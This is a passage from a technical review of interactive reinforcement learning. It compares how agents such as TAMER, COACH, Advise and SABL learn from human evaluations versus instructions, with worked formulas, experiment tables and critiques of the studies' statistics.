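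Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for, but COACH also handled the other two kinds. In further runs with advantage feedback, Wang found that TAMER did not converge when the trainer responded to fewer than 60% of steps, while COACH performed consistently when the trainer responded to about 30% or more.

The TAMER results need some caution because they come from a simplified version, which added each evaluation, multiplied by the learning rate, to a running total. The original moves its prediction towards the evaluation instead, so the two can respond quite differently to the same feedback.

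### Training a robot

A trainer taught a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. Three were simple: following the ball, hiding from it, and approaching it from a distance but backing away when close. The trainer had to build the other two from parts. In one, the robot learned to approach and then turn away from each object separately, and it went back and forth between them when both were present. In the other, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and pressed +4 when it arrived. The robot then went to the cylinder without the ball to lead it.

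The robot learned all five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. With TAMER it learned only the three simple ones and tended to forget old behaviours while learning new ones.

MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case to show how this forgetting could happen. They wanted a TAMER robot to stay still whenever it saw the ball, and to move forward if it saw only the cylinder. They first trained it to stay by giving it many rewards in quick succession, which added up to one large signal. Then they trained it to move forward for the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, but after they rewarded it once for staying, it moved forward.

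Suppose the robot predicts an evaluation of 3 for staying and 2.8 for moving forward. TAMER treats the single reward of +1 as a new measurement of how good staying is, so with a learning rate of 0.2 the prediction for staying drops to $3 + 0.2 \times (1 - 3) = 2.6$, and moving forward now has the higher prediction. A trainer whose praise fades as the robot improves could therefore undo her own training. COACH doesn't have this problem, because any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

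The robot study is a qualitative demonstration, with no success rates or repeated trials, and one of its authors did the training. TAMER's failure with the lure is weak evidence for the advantage reading, because TAMER had no long trace to reward a whole sequence of actions. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* adds that it is unclear how COACH compares with later versions of TAMER, including those that also learn from the environment reward.

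### Deep COACH

The TurtleBot relied on hand-designed image features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) replaced these with a neural network and tested the result, Deep COACH, in Minecraft. As in Deep TAMER, they first trained part of the network to compress images, using 10,000 images from random play.

Deep COACH also changes the learning rule to get more out of each evaluation. Whenever the trainer responds, it stores her evaluation with up to ten of the preceding steps, and it reuses these stored windows in later updates. This reuse is hard to reconcile with reading evaluations as advantages. In the earlier example, a stored +5 for the middle action is out of date once the agent has learned the best action, because the middle action then deserves −5. Deep COACH adjusts each stored action's weight according to how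 much more or less likely the agent is to choose it now, which reduces the influence of abandoned actions, but it doesn't change the stored evaluation.

Deep COACH also adds a reward for keeping the action probabilities close together, so that a few evaluations are enough to change which action is most likely. Arumugam and colleagues had seen the original COACH get stuck repeating a single action, and no amount of feedback could change this. The softmax example shows how this can happen, since a "no" to an action with a probability of 99% lowers its preference by only $0.3 \times 0.01 = 0.003$.

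The agent always takes its most likely action, because random choices would make its behaviour hard to judge. But the trainer then can't tell whether the agent prefers that action slightly or strongly, and the advantage depends on how strong the preference is.

Two of the authors trained agents on two tasks in a square room. In the first, the agent had to walk to a gold block, and both Deep COACH and Deep TAMER learned to reach it consistently within a few episodes. In the second, it had to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. Deep COACH learned this with occasional lapses, while Deep TAMER kept stopping and in some trials permanently forgot what it had learned. The original COACH failed at both tasks. Deep COACH needed fewer than 100 evaluations and 10 to 15 minutes of training. These results come from only five trials of the first task and three of the second.

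The trainers gave less feedback as the agent improved. Arumugam and colleagues take this as a sign that the feedback depended on the agent's policy, but the evidence is weak because the trainers knew the theory and their feedback to Deep TAMER also declined.

### Which kinds of feedback allow convergence

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) calls interpreting the signal correctly one of the main challenges of learning from evaluations. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, looked for a version of COACH that would work with three kinds of feedback:

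- Reward feedback is the immediate reward for the step, without regard to later consequences.
- Policy feedback is 1 if the action matches the policy the trainer has in mind, and 0 otherwise.
- Advantage feedback is the advantage under the agent's current policy.

They found that the original COACH can learn the wrong policy under the first two because it ignores the discount factor. In their example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 at once. With $\gamma = 0.5$, left is worth $4 + 0.5 \times 10 = 9$, so right is better, but COACH values left at $4 + 10 = 14$ and chooses it.

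Their version, E-COACH (Episodic COACH), keeps every action since the start of the episode in the trace at full strength and multiplies the feedback at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. They prove that it converges under all three kinds of feedback, provided the trainer is consistent. With reward feedback, each action gets credit for the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it, which is an estimate of its action value. With advantage feedback, the later evaluations average out to zero, so the long trace adds noise but no bias. The drawback is that late feedback has little effect. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an evaluation fifty steps into an episode has about 0.5% of the weight of one at the start.

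The proof for policy feedback treats the trainer's marks as rewards. An agent that always matches her policy earns $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, and every mismatch removes a term, so matching her at every step is best. But this sum is infinite, and many tasks end at a goal. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent five steps from the goal earns about 4.1 by going straight there. If it steps forward and back forever, it gets a 1 on every other step, for a discounted total of about 5.3. The Q-learning agent in MacGlashan and colleagues' grid had this kind of problem, even though reaching the goal earned it +5.

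Agents don't always fall into this trap. In Shah and colleagues' own test, on a ten-by-ten grid, both E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback. COACH with $\lambda = 0$ avoids the trap altogether, because it uses each mark only to evaluate the action it was given for and never adds the marks up.

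## Treating an evaluation as evidence about which action is right

When a trainer says "right" twice after the same action, the agent can become more confident that she wants that action, rather than record two rewards. Advise, the algorithm that Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced in *Policy Shaping* (2013), works this way. The agent counts the "right" and "wrong" labels for each state-action pair, calculates how likely each action is to be the one the trainer thinks best, and uses those probabilities when it chooses. The labels never enter the reward or the action values, so the agent gains nothing by repeating a loop of actions to collect them.

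### From labels to probabilities

Griffith and colleagues assume that the trainer knows the best action but that some of the labels the agent receives are wrong. The feedback consistency $C$ is the probability that a label correctly indicates whether an action is the best one. At $C = 1$ every label is correct, and at $C = 0.5$ the labels are no more informative than coin tosses.

Suppose an action has received $r$ "right" labels and $w$ "wrong" ones. If the action really is right, the probability of those labels is proportional to $C^r(1-C)^w$. If it isn't, the probability is proportional to $(1-C)^r C^w$. An agent that had no opinion beforehand can compare the two with Bayes' rule, and the common factors cancel:

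$$\Pr(a \text{ is right}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r - w$$

Only the difference $\Delta$ between the number of "right" and "wrong" labels matters, so three "right" labels and one "wrong" count the same as two "right" labels. With $C = 0.8$, a difference of two gives a probability of $0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94$ that the action is right. With $C = 0.55$, even a difference of five gives only 0.73, and reaching 0.94 takes a difference of 14. The less reliable trainer would have to label a right action about 140 times to reach that difference, since a hundred of her labels produce a difference of only about ten.

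This formula looks at one action by itself. Griffith and colleagues also assume that each state has only one best action, so a "right" for one action counts against the others. The probabilities then become

$$\pi_F(s,a) \propto C^{\Delta_{s,a}}(1-C)^{\sum_{j \neq a}\Delta_{s,j}} \propto \left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{\Delta_{s,a}}$$

At $C = 0.8$, each net "right" multiplies an action's weight by four, and each net "wrong" divides it by four. For the car on the left-hand slope, with its three actions, this gives:

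| Labels so far | Accelerate left | Engine off | Accelerate right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| One "wrong" for right | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| One "right" for left | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| Two "right" for left | 89% | 6% | 6% |

The last row gives 89% instead of 94% because the agent now starts from one chance in three, not one in two.

### Combining the labels with the agent's own experience

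The agent also learns from the environment reward, using a method called Bayesian Q-learning. This keeps a probability distribution for each action value instead of a single estimate. By drawing samples from the distributions, the agent can estimate how likely each action is to have the highest value, which gives it a policy of its own, $\pi_R$. Advise multiplies the two policies and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1:

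$$\pi(s,a) \propto \pi_R(s,a)\,\pi_F(s,a)$$

Suppose the car's early experience misleads it into giving accelerating right a 60% chance of being the best action, and accelerating left and coasting 20% each. After the trainer evaluates accelerating left as "right" once, the combined policy gives left 50%, right 37.5% and coasting 12.5%. After a second such evaluation, left has 80%. If $C$ were 0.5, the trainer's policy would give all three actions the same probability, and the car would follow its own experience.

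The multiplication is the correct way to combine two sources whose errors are independent. It also makes Advise a close relative of action biasing, which adds a weighted evaluation to the action values only when the agent chooses. The link is easiest to see for an agent that picks actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ sets how random its choices are. Multiplying by the trainer's policy then gives

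$$\pi(s,a) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a) + \tau \ln\frac{C}{1-C}\,\Delta_{s,a}}{\tau}\right)$$

Each net label therefore acts as a bonus of $\tau \ln\frac{C}{1-C}$. The bonus is $1.39\,\tau$ at $C = 0.8$, $0.20\,\tau$ at $C = 0.55$ and zero at $C = 0.5$. With action biasing, the designer must find a suitable bonus by trial and error, whereas Advise calculates it from the trainer's reliability.

### Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher

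Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on two small games. In Pac-Man, the agent had to eat two food pellets on a five-by-five grid while avoiding a ghost. In Frogger, it had to cross a four-by-four grid with two moving cars and two water hazards. The agent gained 500 points for winning, lost 500 for dying and lost one for each step.

A person first marked the best action in every state. A program then acted as the teacher, labelling the agent's actions with a chosen consistency $C$ and likelihood $L$, the probability that an action received any label. Where a state had several best actions, the researchers took ten points off all but one to satisfy the assumption of a single best action.

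They compared Advise with reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing, in which the feedback sometimes determines the agent's action. The scores below cover 300 games. A score of 0 means no improvement over the same learner without a teacher, and 1 appears to mean the highest possible total.

| Labels | Game | Reward shaping | Action biasing | Control sharing | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
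| Every action, all correct ($L = 1$, $C = 1$) | Pac-Man | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| | Frogger | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| One action in ten, all correct ($L = 0.1$, $C = 1$) | Pac-Man | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| | Frogger | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Half the actions, 80% correct ($L = 0.5$, $C = 0.8$) | Pac-Man | 0.17 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.13 |
| | Frogger | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
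| Every action, 55% correct ($L = 1$, $C = 0.55$) | Pac-Man | −0.47 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.01 |
| | Frogger | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.02 |

Two column headings in the published table of these numbers conflict with the paper's text. The table gives $L = 0.1$ and $C = 1.0$ for "reduced consistency" and $L = 1.0$ and $C = 0.55$ for "reduced frequency", as does a shorter version of the paper by Griffith and colleagues. The text and the learning curves have these values the other way round. The text also cites the column containing −2.87 as the most extreme effect of inconsistent labels, so the column names are evidently right and the $L$ and $C$ values under them are swapped.

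Advise had the highest score in six of the eight cases. Action biasing did better in Pac-Man with moderate feedback, and its small lead in Frogger with 55% correct labels is well within the spread of the results. With those labels, Advise did about as well as an agent with no teacher, which is about the best one can expect when labels are so close to chance. The other methods gave the bad labels too much weight. Under control sharing, for example, a single label was enough to hand over control in that state, and the agent regained it by only a thousandth per step.

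Reward shaping caused the agent to loop, as its critics predict. In Frogger, the agent could get stuck in a loop forever if a label was worth more than one point, so Griffith and colleagues had to cap the reward at one point. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until the ghost approached.

The comparison somewhat favored Advise, which received the true value of $C$ in every case, while the other methods kept settings that the researchers had tuned for perfect feedback. Griffith and colleagues partly addressed this by testing action biasing with other reward sizes. In Pac-Man, a label worth 1,000 points helped when 80% of the labels were correct but seriously hurt performance when 55% were. No single size suited both cases, which supports their argument for including the trainer's reliability in the calculation.

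They also enlarged Frogger to a six-by-six grid with four cars and 33,360 states. With half the actions labelled and 80% of the labels correct, an agent using Advise still learned faster than one without a teacher, but the other three methods made almost no difference. In those methods, the influence of the human feedback faded at a rate chosen for the small game, so it was gone long before the agent had learned the large one. A designer could choose a slower rate, but would have to search for the right one again for every new task.

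### Why this is not a test of informative advice

Bignold and colleagues describe this experiment very differently. They say that an Advise trainer recommends actions, a TAMER trainer gives yes/no evaluations, and informative advice helps the agent more in most cases, whatever its accuracy. They add that the comparison may be biased, since a recommendation contains more bits of information than an evaluation.

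In the original, the teacher says "right" or "wrong" after the agent has acted, and nobody recommends an action. Zhang and colleagues accordingly place Advise under learning from evaluative feedback. All four methods receive the same kind of labels, equally often and with the same error rate. TAMER is not one of the four, although its creators, Knox and Stone, also proposed two that are, action biasing and control sharing.

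The experiment compares several ways of using evaluative advice. It provides good evidence that an agent can learn more from being told "right" by treating this as evidence about which action is correct than by treating it as a reward, but it provides no evidence that informative advice teaches faster.

The mistake is easy to make because the algorithm is called Advise, and Griffith and colleagues write of using feedback as "direct policy advice". Bignold and colleagues also equate informative advice with policy shaping, which would make any policy-shaping method informative.

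### What the formula takes for granted

The agent needs a value for $C$, but nobody knows the true value for a real person. Griffith and colleagues tested wrong estimates when the true value was 0.8. An estimate of 0.55 lost most of the benefit. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in both games, though they warn that overestimates can lead to a worse policy when feedback is rare. This is because an agent that trusts its labels completely drops the best action after one mistaken "wrong". The action gets another chance once the other actions have collected their own "wrong" labels, which happens soon if labels are frequent but may take a very long time if they are rare. Later extensions, such as *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025), estimate $C$ during training.

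A low $C$ isn't necessarily a problem if the agent knows about it, since a trainer's feedback is useless only when $C = 0.5$. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) points out that a trainer who is always wrong is as helpful as one who is always right, because the agent can reverse every label.

Advise also treats each label as independent evidence, but real mistakes tend to repeat. A trainer who thinks that backing up the left-hand hill is wrong will say so every time. After three such labels, an agent with $C = 0.8$ multiplies its odds against that action by 64, and more labels from her increase the error.

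Trainers can be inconsistent on purpose, too. A NeurIPS referee of *Policy Shaping* gave the example of a rat learning to pull a chain. The trainer first rewards it for coming near the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues replied that the early feedback guides exploration, after which the agent's own learning should produce the right behaviour. That is optimistic, because Advise never discards a label. If the trainer has said "right" ten times for staying near the chain, then at $C = 0.8$ this action keeps about a million times the weight of an unlabelled one. The trainer would have to cancel those labels with "wrong" labels or give the better action even more "right" labels. The people who praised a step from a badly behaved dog and scolded the same step from a good one would cause the same problem.

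Assuming there is one best action does less harm than it seems to. If the trainer says "right" equally often to two good actions, their weights rise together and the agent uses both. A problem arises when she says "wrong" to a good action because she has a different one in mind.

Timing is a more practical limit. Advise applies every label to the action just taken, and Griffith and colleagues left delays for later work. The same referee suggested that the method might handle some delay by treating late labels as noise. A lower $C$ does make the agent more cautious, but if a trainer is always one step late, Advise consistently applies her labels to the wrong action, and the formula cannot detect this.

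### Human teachers

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested the method with 26 volunteers. The volunteers watched five-minute videos of Pac-Man games on two boards and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man stood still for a moment after each move, so there was little doubt which move a label referred to. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) nonetheless described the method as tested only with a simulated teacher.

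Everyone judged the same moves. The researchers then gave each person's labels to new Q-learning agents before their first game, with $C$ set to 0.7. They used the formula that considers each action separately, so an agent could accept several good actions in the same state. The score is the average over 1,000 games of learning:

| Source of the labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
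| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| Volunteers, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| Volunteers told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| Volunteers told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

The simulated teacher raised the score by 18 points on each board, and the volunteers raised it by 36 and 59. Cederborg and colleagues had expected the simulated teacher to do better. It knew one policy that always won and called every other move wrong, including moves from other winning strategies. The volunteers accepted several good strategies. They did better than a teacher with a single fixed plan, which is easier to beat than a perfect teacher.

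This shows that ordinary people's labels contain the kind of information Advise needs, but not how well people could train an agent live, when they would have to keep up with its moves and might change their standards as it improved.

### What silence means

On average, the volunteers gave no feedback on 30% of the moves. Advise ignores these moves, but a trainer's silence may be informative. Cederborg and colleagues therefore gave the volunteers new instructions and had them judge mirror images of the same videos. They told 13 people that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other 13 that it would take silence to mean it could have done better.

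Labels from people told that silence meant "good" were less useful than before. Their instructions asked them to press "bad" whenever Pac-Man could have done better, so they may have labeled moves "bad" that were merely imperfect, much as the simulated teacher did.

The researchers also changed how the agent interpreted silence. Agents learned best when they counted it as "right", even if the trainer had been told that it meant "bad". This may be due more to the videos than to the trainers. The researchers had played the games in the videos, and their moves were better than random ones. An agent given a "good" for every move in the videos did better than one given a "bad" for every move, so any rule that favoured those moves had an advantage.

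Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), took a different approach. Their algorithm, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), works out the meaning of silence from the trainer's habits. It assumes that she misjudges an action with probability $\varepsilon$. If she thinks the action was right, she stays silent with probability $\mu^+$ and otherwise praises it. If she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability $\mu^-$ and otherwise punishes it. The chances of silence are then

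$$\Pr(\text{silence} \mid \text{right}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$$

$$\Pr(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

A trainer with $\mu^+ = 0.1$, $\mu^- = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$ praises most right actions but rarely punishes wrong ones. She is silent after 14% of right actions and 86% of wrong ones, so her silence multiplies the odds that the action was wrong by about six. For a trainer with the opposite habits, silence is equally strong evidence that the action was right. If a trainer is equally likely to stay silent about right and wrong actions ($\mu^+ = \mu^-$), silence carries no information, and SABL's calculation reduces to Advise's $\pi_F$ with $C = 1 - \varepsilon$.

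Many trainers respond more often to right actions than to wrong ones. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), volunteers trained a cartoon dog to chase away rats that came from twelve different points. In 125 of 227 sessions, the trainers responded to most right actions but to fewer than half of the wrong ones. They usually responded to both in 93 sessions and mainly to mistakes in six. The researchers had sought out dog trainers, who often work with rewards alone. Among paid online workers who trained the same dog, trainers usually responded to both in 151 sessions and mainly to right actions in 25.

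A designer can't know a trainer's habits in advance, so a second version, I-SABL, infers them. Once explicit feedback has shown the right action in some situations, the agent can check whether the trainer tends to give no feedback after right actions or after wrong ones. It can then use this to interpret silence in situations where it is still unsure which action is right.

In one study with volunteers, SABL learned a completely correct policy in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two learners that recorded labels as +1 or −1 and chose the action with the highest average. SABL assumed a balanced trainer and therefore ignored silence, so its lead came from how it handled explicit labels. This included counting only the last keypress after each action, which let trainers correct a slip. In the other study, which isolates the value of silence, most trainers relied on praise, and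 I-SABL learned a completely correct policy in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL.

Simulated trainers show what happens when an agent misreads silence. In a 15-by-15 grid, the agent had to work out which of 192 possible policies the trainer wanted. These are the average numbers of steps it needed:

| Trainer | Agent reads silence correctly | Agent ignores silence | Agent reads silence the wrong way round | Agent infers the trainer's habits (I-SABL) |
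|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly praises | 65 | 153 | Usually failed | 69 |
| Mostly punishes | 51 | 191 | Usually failed | 76 |

Ignoring silence slows the agent's learning, but misreading it can stop the agent from learning at all. A fixed rule such as "silence means good" is therefore risky, even though it worked best in Cederborg and colleagues' Pac-Man games. With the trainer who mostly praises, the agent would treat every uncorrected mistake as a success.

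I-SABL assumes that a trainer's habits stay the same throughout a session, but some trainers change theirs. One volunteer began by rewarding every correct response and ignoring mistakes, then gave rewards only at random as the dog improved. An agent that had learned early on to treat this volunteer's silence as a sign of a mistake would have become less confident in correct actions it had already learned.

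## Experiments comparing the two kinds of advice

An instruction can carry more information than an evaluation, but this helps only if people give instructions readily and correctly. Bignold and colleagues tested whether people do so in their Mountain Car trial. They recruited twenty students who were new to machine learning and assigned ten to each kind of advice. Each student advised one car for one episode, with half a second to respond to each step. The evaluative group pressed one key to agree with the car's last action and another to disagree, while the informative group pressed a key for left or right.

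### How often people gave advice, and how often it was right

The informative group gave advice on more than twice as many steps as the evaluative group. A well-advised car reaches the goal sooner, leaving its adviser fewer steps to comment on, so Bignold and colleagues prefer to measure engagement by the interaction rate, the share of steps on which the person gave advice. This rate was almost twice as high in the informative group, whose advice was also correct almost twice as often.

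Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the evaluators must have been right only about half the time, even though they knew the solution to the task. Their labels had a consistency close to 0.5, the level at which they would have no effect on Advise.

| Measure | Group with the higher score | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps with advice | Informative | 2.25 | 0.037 |
| Interaction rate | Informative | 1.68 | 0.110 |
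| Accuracy of the advice | Informative | 14.58 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Own rating: understood the task beforehand | Evaluative | 2.06 | 0.054 |
| Own rating: understood the task afterwards | No clear difference | 0.39 | 0.698 |
| Own rating: the car followed the advice | Informative | 1.66 | 0.115 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the kind of advice had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05, but Bignold and colleagues set the limit at 0.1146 because they had so few participants. That number is also the p-value for the last row of the table, so the limit is just high enough for that result to count as significant. A limit taken from the results does not protect against chance findings. At 0.05, the difference in the number of steps is significant, but the difference in interaction rate, the measure they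 prefer, is not. A standard correction for running six tests lowers the limit to about 0.008, and then only the difference in accuracy is significant.

The difference in accuracy passes any reasonable significance threshold, but the result is almost too strong. Bignold and colleagues report an average of 9.15 steps with advice per person across both groups. Since the evaluators gave less than half as much advice as the informative group, a typical evaluator pressed a key about six times. With so few presses, chance alone would give the evaluators' accuracy scores a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, but a t of 14.58 requires a standard deviation of about 11 or less. Either the 9.15 counts something else or the evaluators' scores were unusually uniform. The informative group was very probably more accurate, but the size of its lead is less certain.

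The questionnaire results were more mixed. The informative group had more confidence in its own advice, and most people in both groups were happy with how much time they had spent. Before starting, the evaluative group felt it understood the task better, although the two groups' explanations differed only in how to use the keys. Bignold and colleagues suggest that evaluating may be easier to understand.

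### Late advice

Bignold and colleagues suspect that many of the evaluations were late rather than mistaken. Suppose the car is rolling left and wrongly accelerates right. A student decides to disagree, but by the time she presses the key, the car has taken another step and accelerated left, so her "disagree" counts against a good move. An equally late "left" would still have been correct, because the car should keep accelerating left while it is rolling left.

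By a rough calculation, this could explain most of the gap. An untrained car that picks among its three actions at random is right a third of the time. If a student judges every action perfectly but each keypress arrives one step late, her evaluation is correct only when two successive actions are both right (1/9 of the time) or both wrong (4/9), for a total of 56%. If she approves of two thirds of the actions she evaluates, as these students did on average, the figure drops to 44%. A late instruction is wrong only if the best direction has just changed. If that happens every twenty steps, late instructions are right 95% of the time, about twice as often as late evaluations. The two groups could therefore have understood the task equally well.

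Late feedback is wrong less often as the car improves. Once the car chooses correctly 90% of the time, an evaluator who judges every action correctly but always responds one step late gives the right feedback 82% of the time.

The location of the errors fits this explanation. In the informative group, most errors came in the states where the best direction changes, as expected if people knew the rule but applied it slightly too late. The evaluators' errors had no obvious pattern. Matching each recorded evaluation to the previous action and checking whether accuracy rises would test the explanation more directly.

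Delay may not be the only cause. Bignold and colleagues point out that an evaluator has to assess both the situation and the car's choice, while someone giving instructions can follow a simple rule and only has to watch the car. An instruction also took effect at once, while an evaluation only changed the reward, so the evaluators may have felt that their car was ignoring them and lost interest. The instructed cars reached higher speeds and visited more states, so the two groups weren't responding to the same situations. The kind of advice and the algorithm that used it both differed, and either could have affected how people taught.

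In a task where the right action changes at every step, such as a maze full of turns, telling the agent "left" too late would be as useless as telling it "wrong" too late. If the agent pauses after each move, as Pac-Man did in Cederborg and colleagues' videos, both kinds of advice can arrive on time.

The result also depends on advisers knowing the solution. If it had not been explained to them, a student might have kept sending the car straight towards the goal. Bignold and colleagues expect people to need special preparation before advising an agent on an unfamiliar task.

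### What agents learned from human teachers

In his master's thesis, *Learning from Human Feedback*, Kircher (2019) measured how well agents performed after people had taught them in each way. He used TAMER for evaluations and, for instructions, a method called Advice, which learns a model of what the person recommends and can apply it to similar states. Neither method used the environment reward in the first two studies. The methods differed in their learning rule as well as their input, but both agents retained what their teachers had told them.

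Five people trained Mountain Car agents with both methods, in random order. After a practice episode, each person did three training runs per method, each of seven episodes of up to 200 steps. To allow for reaction time, TAMER applied each evaluation to the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.9 seconds earlier.

The agents trained with instructions later reached the goal in 90.2% of test episodes, compared with 18.4% for those trained with evaluations. During training, the instructed agents averaged a total reward of −1,118 over seven episodes. The evaluated agents averaged −1,366, barely better than the −1,400 for never reaching the goal. People gave about the same amount of advice in both conditions, so the amount doesn't explain the difference.

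Kircher reports a p-value of 0.0008 for the difference in training reward, but his test treats fifteen pairs of runs as independent although they came from five people. With one pair of scores per person, the same kind of test could not give a p-value below 0.0625, even if all five did better with instructions.

Cars trained by evaluation often got stuck using only one direction. TAMER always takes the action with the highest predicted evaluation, so a few mistaken "bad" presses can make it stop taking a good action. The trainer then cannot praise that action until she has criticised the alternative enough for the car to switch back. A trainer giving instructions can name the missing action.

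Kircher then changed how the learner represented states and actions to make it less sensitive to wrong feedback. He also gave people longer breaks between episodes and let them end a run early. With five new trainers, the evaluated agents succeeded in 72% of test episodes and the instructed agents in 75%. The gap shrank from 72 percentage points to three, although people still gave the same two kinds of advice. It shrank mostly because the evaluated agents improved, but the instructed agents also did worse than before, possibly because the new representation captured less of what their trainers had taught.

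People's preferences also differed between the two studies. In the first, four of the five participants found instructions easier to give and the fifth saw no difference. In the second, two preferred giving instructions, two preferred evaluating and one had no preference. One person liked evaluating because the screen displayed the car's acceleration, but another found it harder because he had to watch both the display and the car.

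The second study also gives a reason to doubt that more advice means better teaching. The evaluators pressed fewer keys as training went on (p = 0.006), while the decrease among people giving instructions was not significant (p = 0.09). People ended five of the evaluative runs early and two of the informative ones. Kircher suggests that evaluators have to watch the agent and so notice when it has learned the task, whereas people can keep giving instructions without paying much attention. The same habit may partly explain why Bignold and colleagues' informative group had a higher interaction rate.

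### Removing the delay

If delay were the evaluator's only disadvantage, evaluations should work about as well as instructions when people have time to think. Kircher tested a slower task in which a taxi on a grid had to pick up and deliver passengers while avoiding hazards. An arrow showed where the taxi was about to go, so evaluators judged its next move instead of its last one. The taxi moved every 1.2 seconds in one version and every 0.8 seconds in the other. Five people taught it, giving at most twenty evaluations or instructions per episode.

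| Version | Evaluations: episodes in which the taxi delivered everyone | Instructions: episodes in which the taxi delivered everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.8 of 12 | 7.2 of 7.6 |
| Fast | 1.2 of 11.6 | 8.0 of 9.2 |

These are averages per training run. Runs with instructions were shorter because people stopped once they were satisfied. In the slow version, they took 6.1 minutes, compared with 8.6 minutes for runs with evaluations. All five people found instructions easier to give.

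Instructions therefore still did much better than evaluations, even though delay was much less of a problem. One reason is that an evaluator may have to reject several directions before the taxi proposes the right one, which quickly uses up the twenty messages allowed. Kircher notes that this gets worse with more actions, although having more actions also makes it harder to design controls for giving instructions. The algorithms differed more here than in Mountain Car, because the taxi both obeyed each instruction immediately and learned from it.

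Experiments with simulated teachers had not shown this gap. When a program supplied the advice, both methods learned the taxi task quickly and performed about equally well in Mountain Car. Unlike people, the program never changed how it gave feedback.

### When the teacher doesn't know the answer

Kircher also used Lunar Lander, in which the agent must land a simulated spacecraft without crashing. He trained these agents himself after a lot of practice. His agents landed safely in 83.6% of test episodes when trained with instructions alone, and never when trained with evaluations alone. A standard deep reinforcement learning agent without human help landed safely in 63.6%, after 200 training episodes compared with 30 for Kircher's agents.

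He then combined the human input with the environment reward, using two of the methods that Knox and Stone had tested. With action biasing, the agent landed safely 48.4% of the time when trained with instructions and 7.2% when trained with evaluations. With control sharing, the figures were 41.2% and 12%. Within each method, both kinds of advice affected the agent's choices in the same way, so these comparisons are fairer than most. But each condition had five runs, all by a single trainer, who had designed the experiment.

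Two people without this experience tried the action-biasing versions. After their first attempt, no agent landed safely more than 1% of the time with either kind of advice. When they tried again a week later, one person's agent reached 44% with instructions, but the other three agents still landed safely at most 1% of the time. Being able to specify the right action doesn't help much when the person doesn't yet know what it is. Evaluations didn't help these beginners either, so the results don't support the idea that people can successfully judge a task before they know how to do it.

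### Instructions that last

Kircher's simulations suggest that agents lose much of the value of instructions when they follow each one for only a single step, as in Bignold and colleagues' trial. He compared agents that followed each instruction only once with agents that learned a model of the instructions. In Mountain Car with the environment reward, the agents that followed each instruction once did not do substantially better than an unaided learner, while those that learned a model were among the fastest learners. The simulated teacher gave instructions only occasionally, and between them the agents without a model went back to their own poor choices. This interrupted the long runs in one direction that the car needs to build up speed.

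Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, designed an agent that makes an instruction last. Like an object that keeps moving after a push, the agent continues to follow an instruction for a set number of steps:

1. When the person says "right", the agent moves right immediately and stores "right" as the advice for its current state.
2. It keeps moving right for, say, five steps and also stores "right" for any state on the way that has no advice yet.
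3. If it later returns to one of these states, it follows the stored advice without waiting for the person to repeat it. A new instruction replaces the old one.
4. In states without advice, it chooses by Bayesian Q-learning from the environment reward.

In the test task, the agent had to find an injured person in a building with a radiation leak and take him to the exit. When each instruction lasted five steps, the agent needed only two words, "down" and "right", to finish in ten steps in every episode. With four words, it took a slightly longer route of twelve steps that avoided the radiation.

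Krening and Feigh compared this agent with one that used Advise, which they call Policy Shaping. They first used a simulated teacher that had one advised action for each state. The teacher gave that action to the first agent as an instruction, and told the Policy Shaping agent whether its choice had matched. The instructed agent learned faster from advice on 20% of steps than the Policy Shaping agent did from evaluations on 98%.

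Then 24 people aged 18 to 62 taught both agents by speaking to them. Krening and Feigh randomly assigned which agent each person taught first, because the order could affect the comparison. People stopped teaching an agent when it was doing what they wanted or when they no longer wanted to continue.

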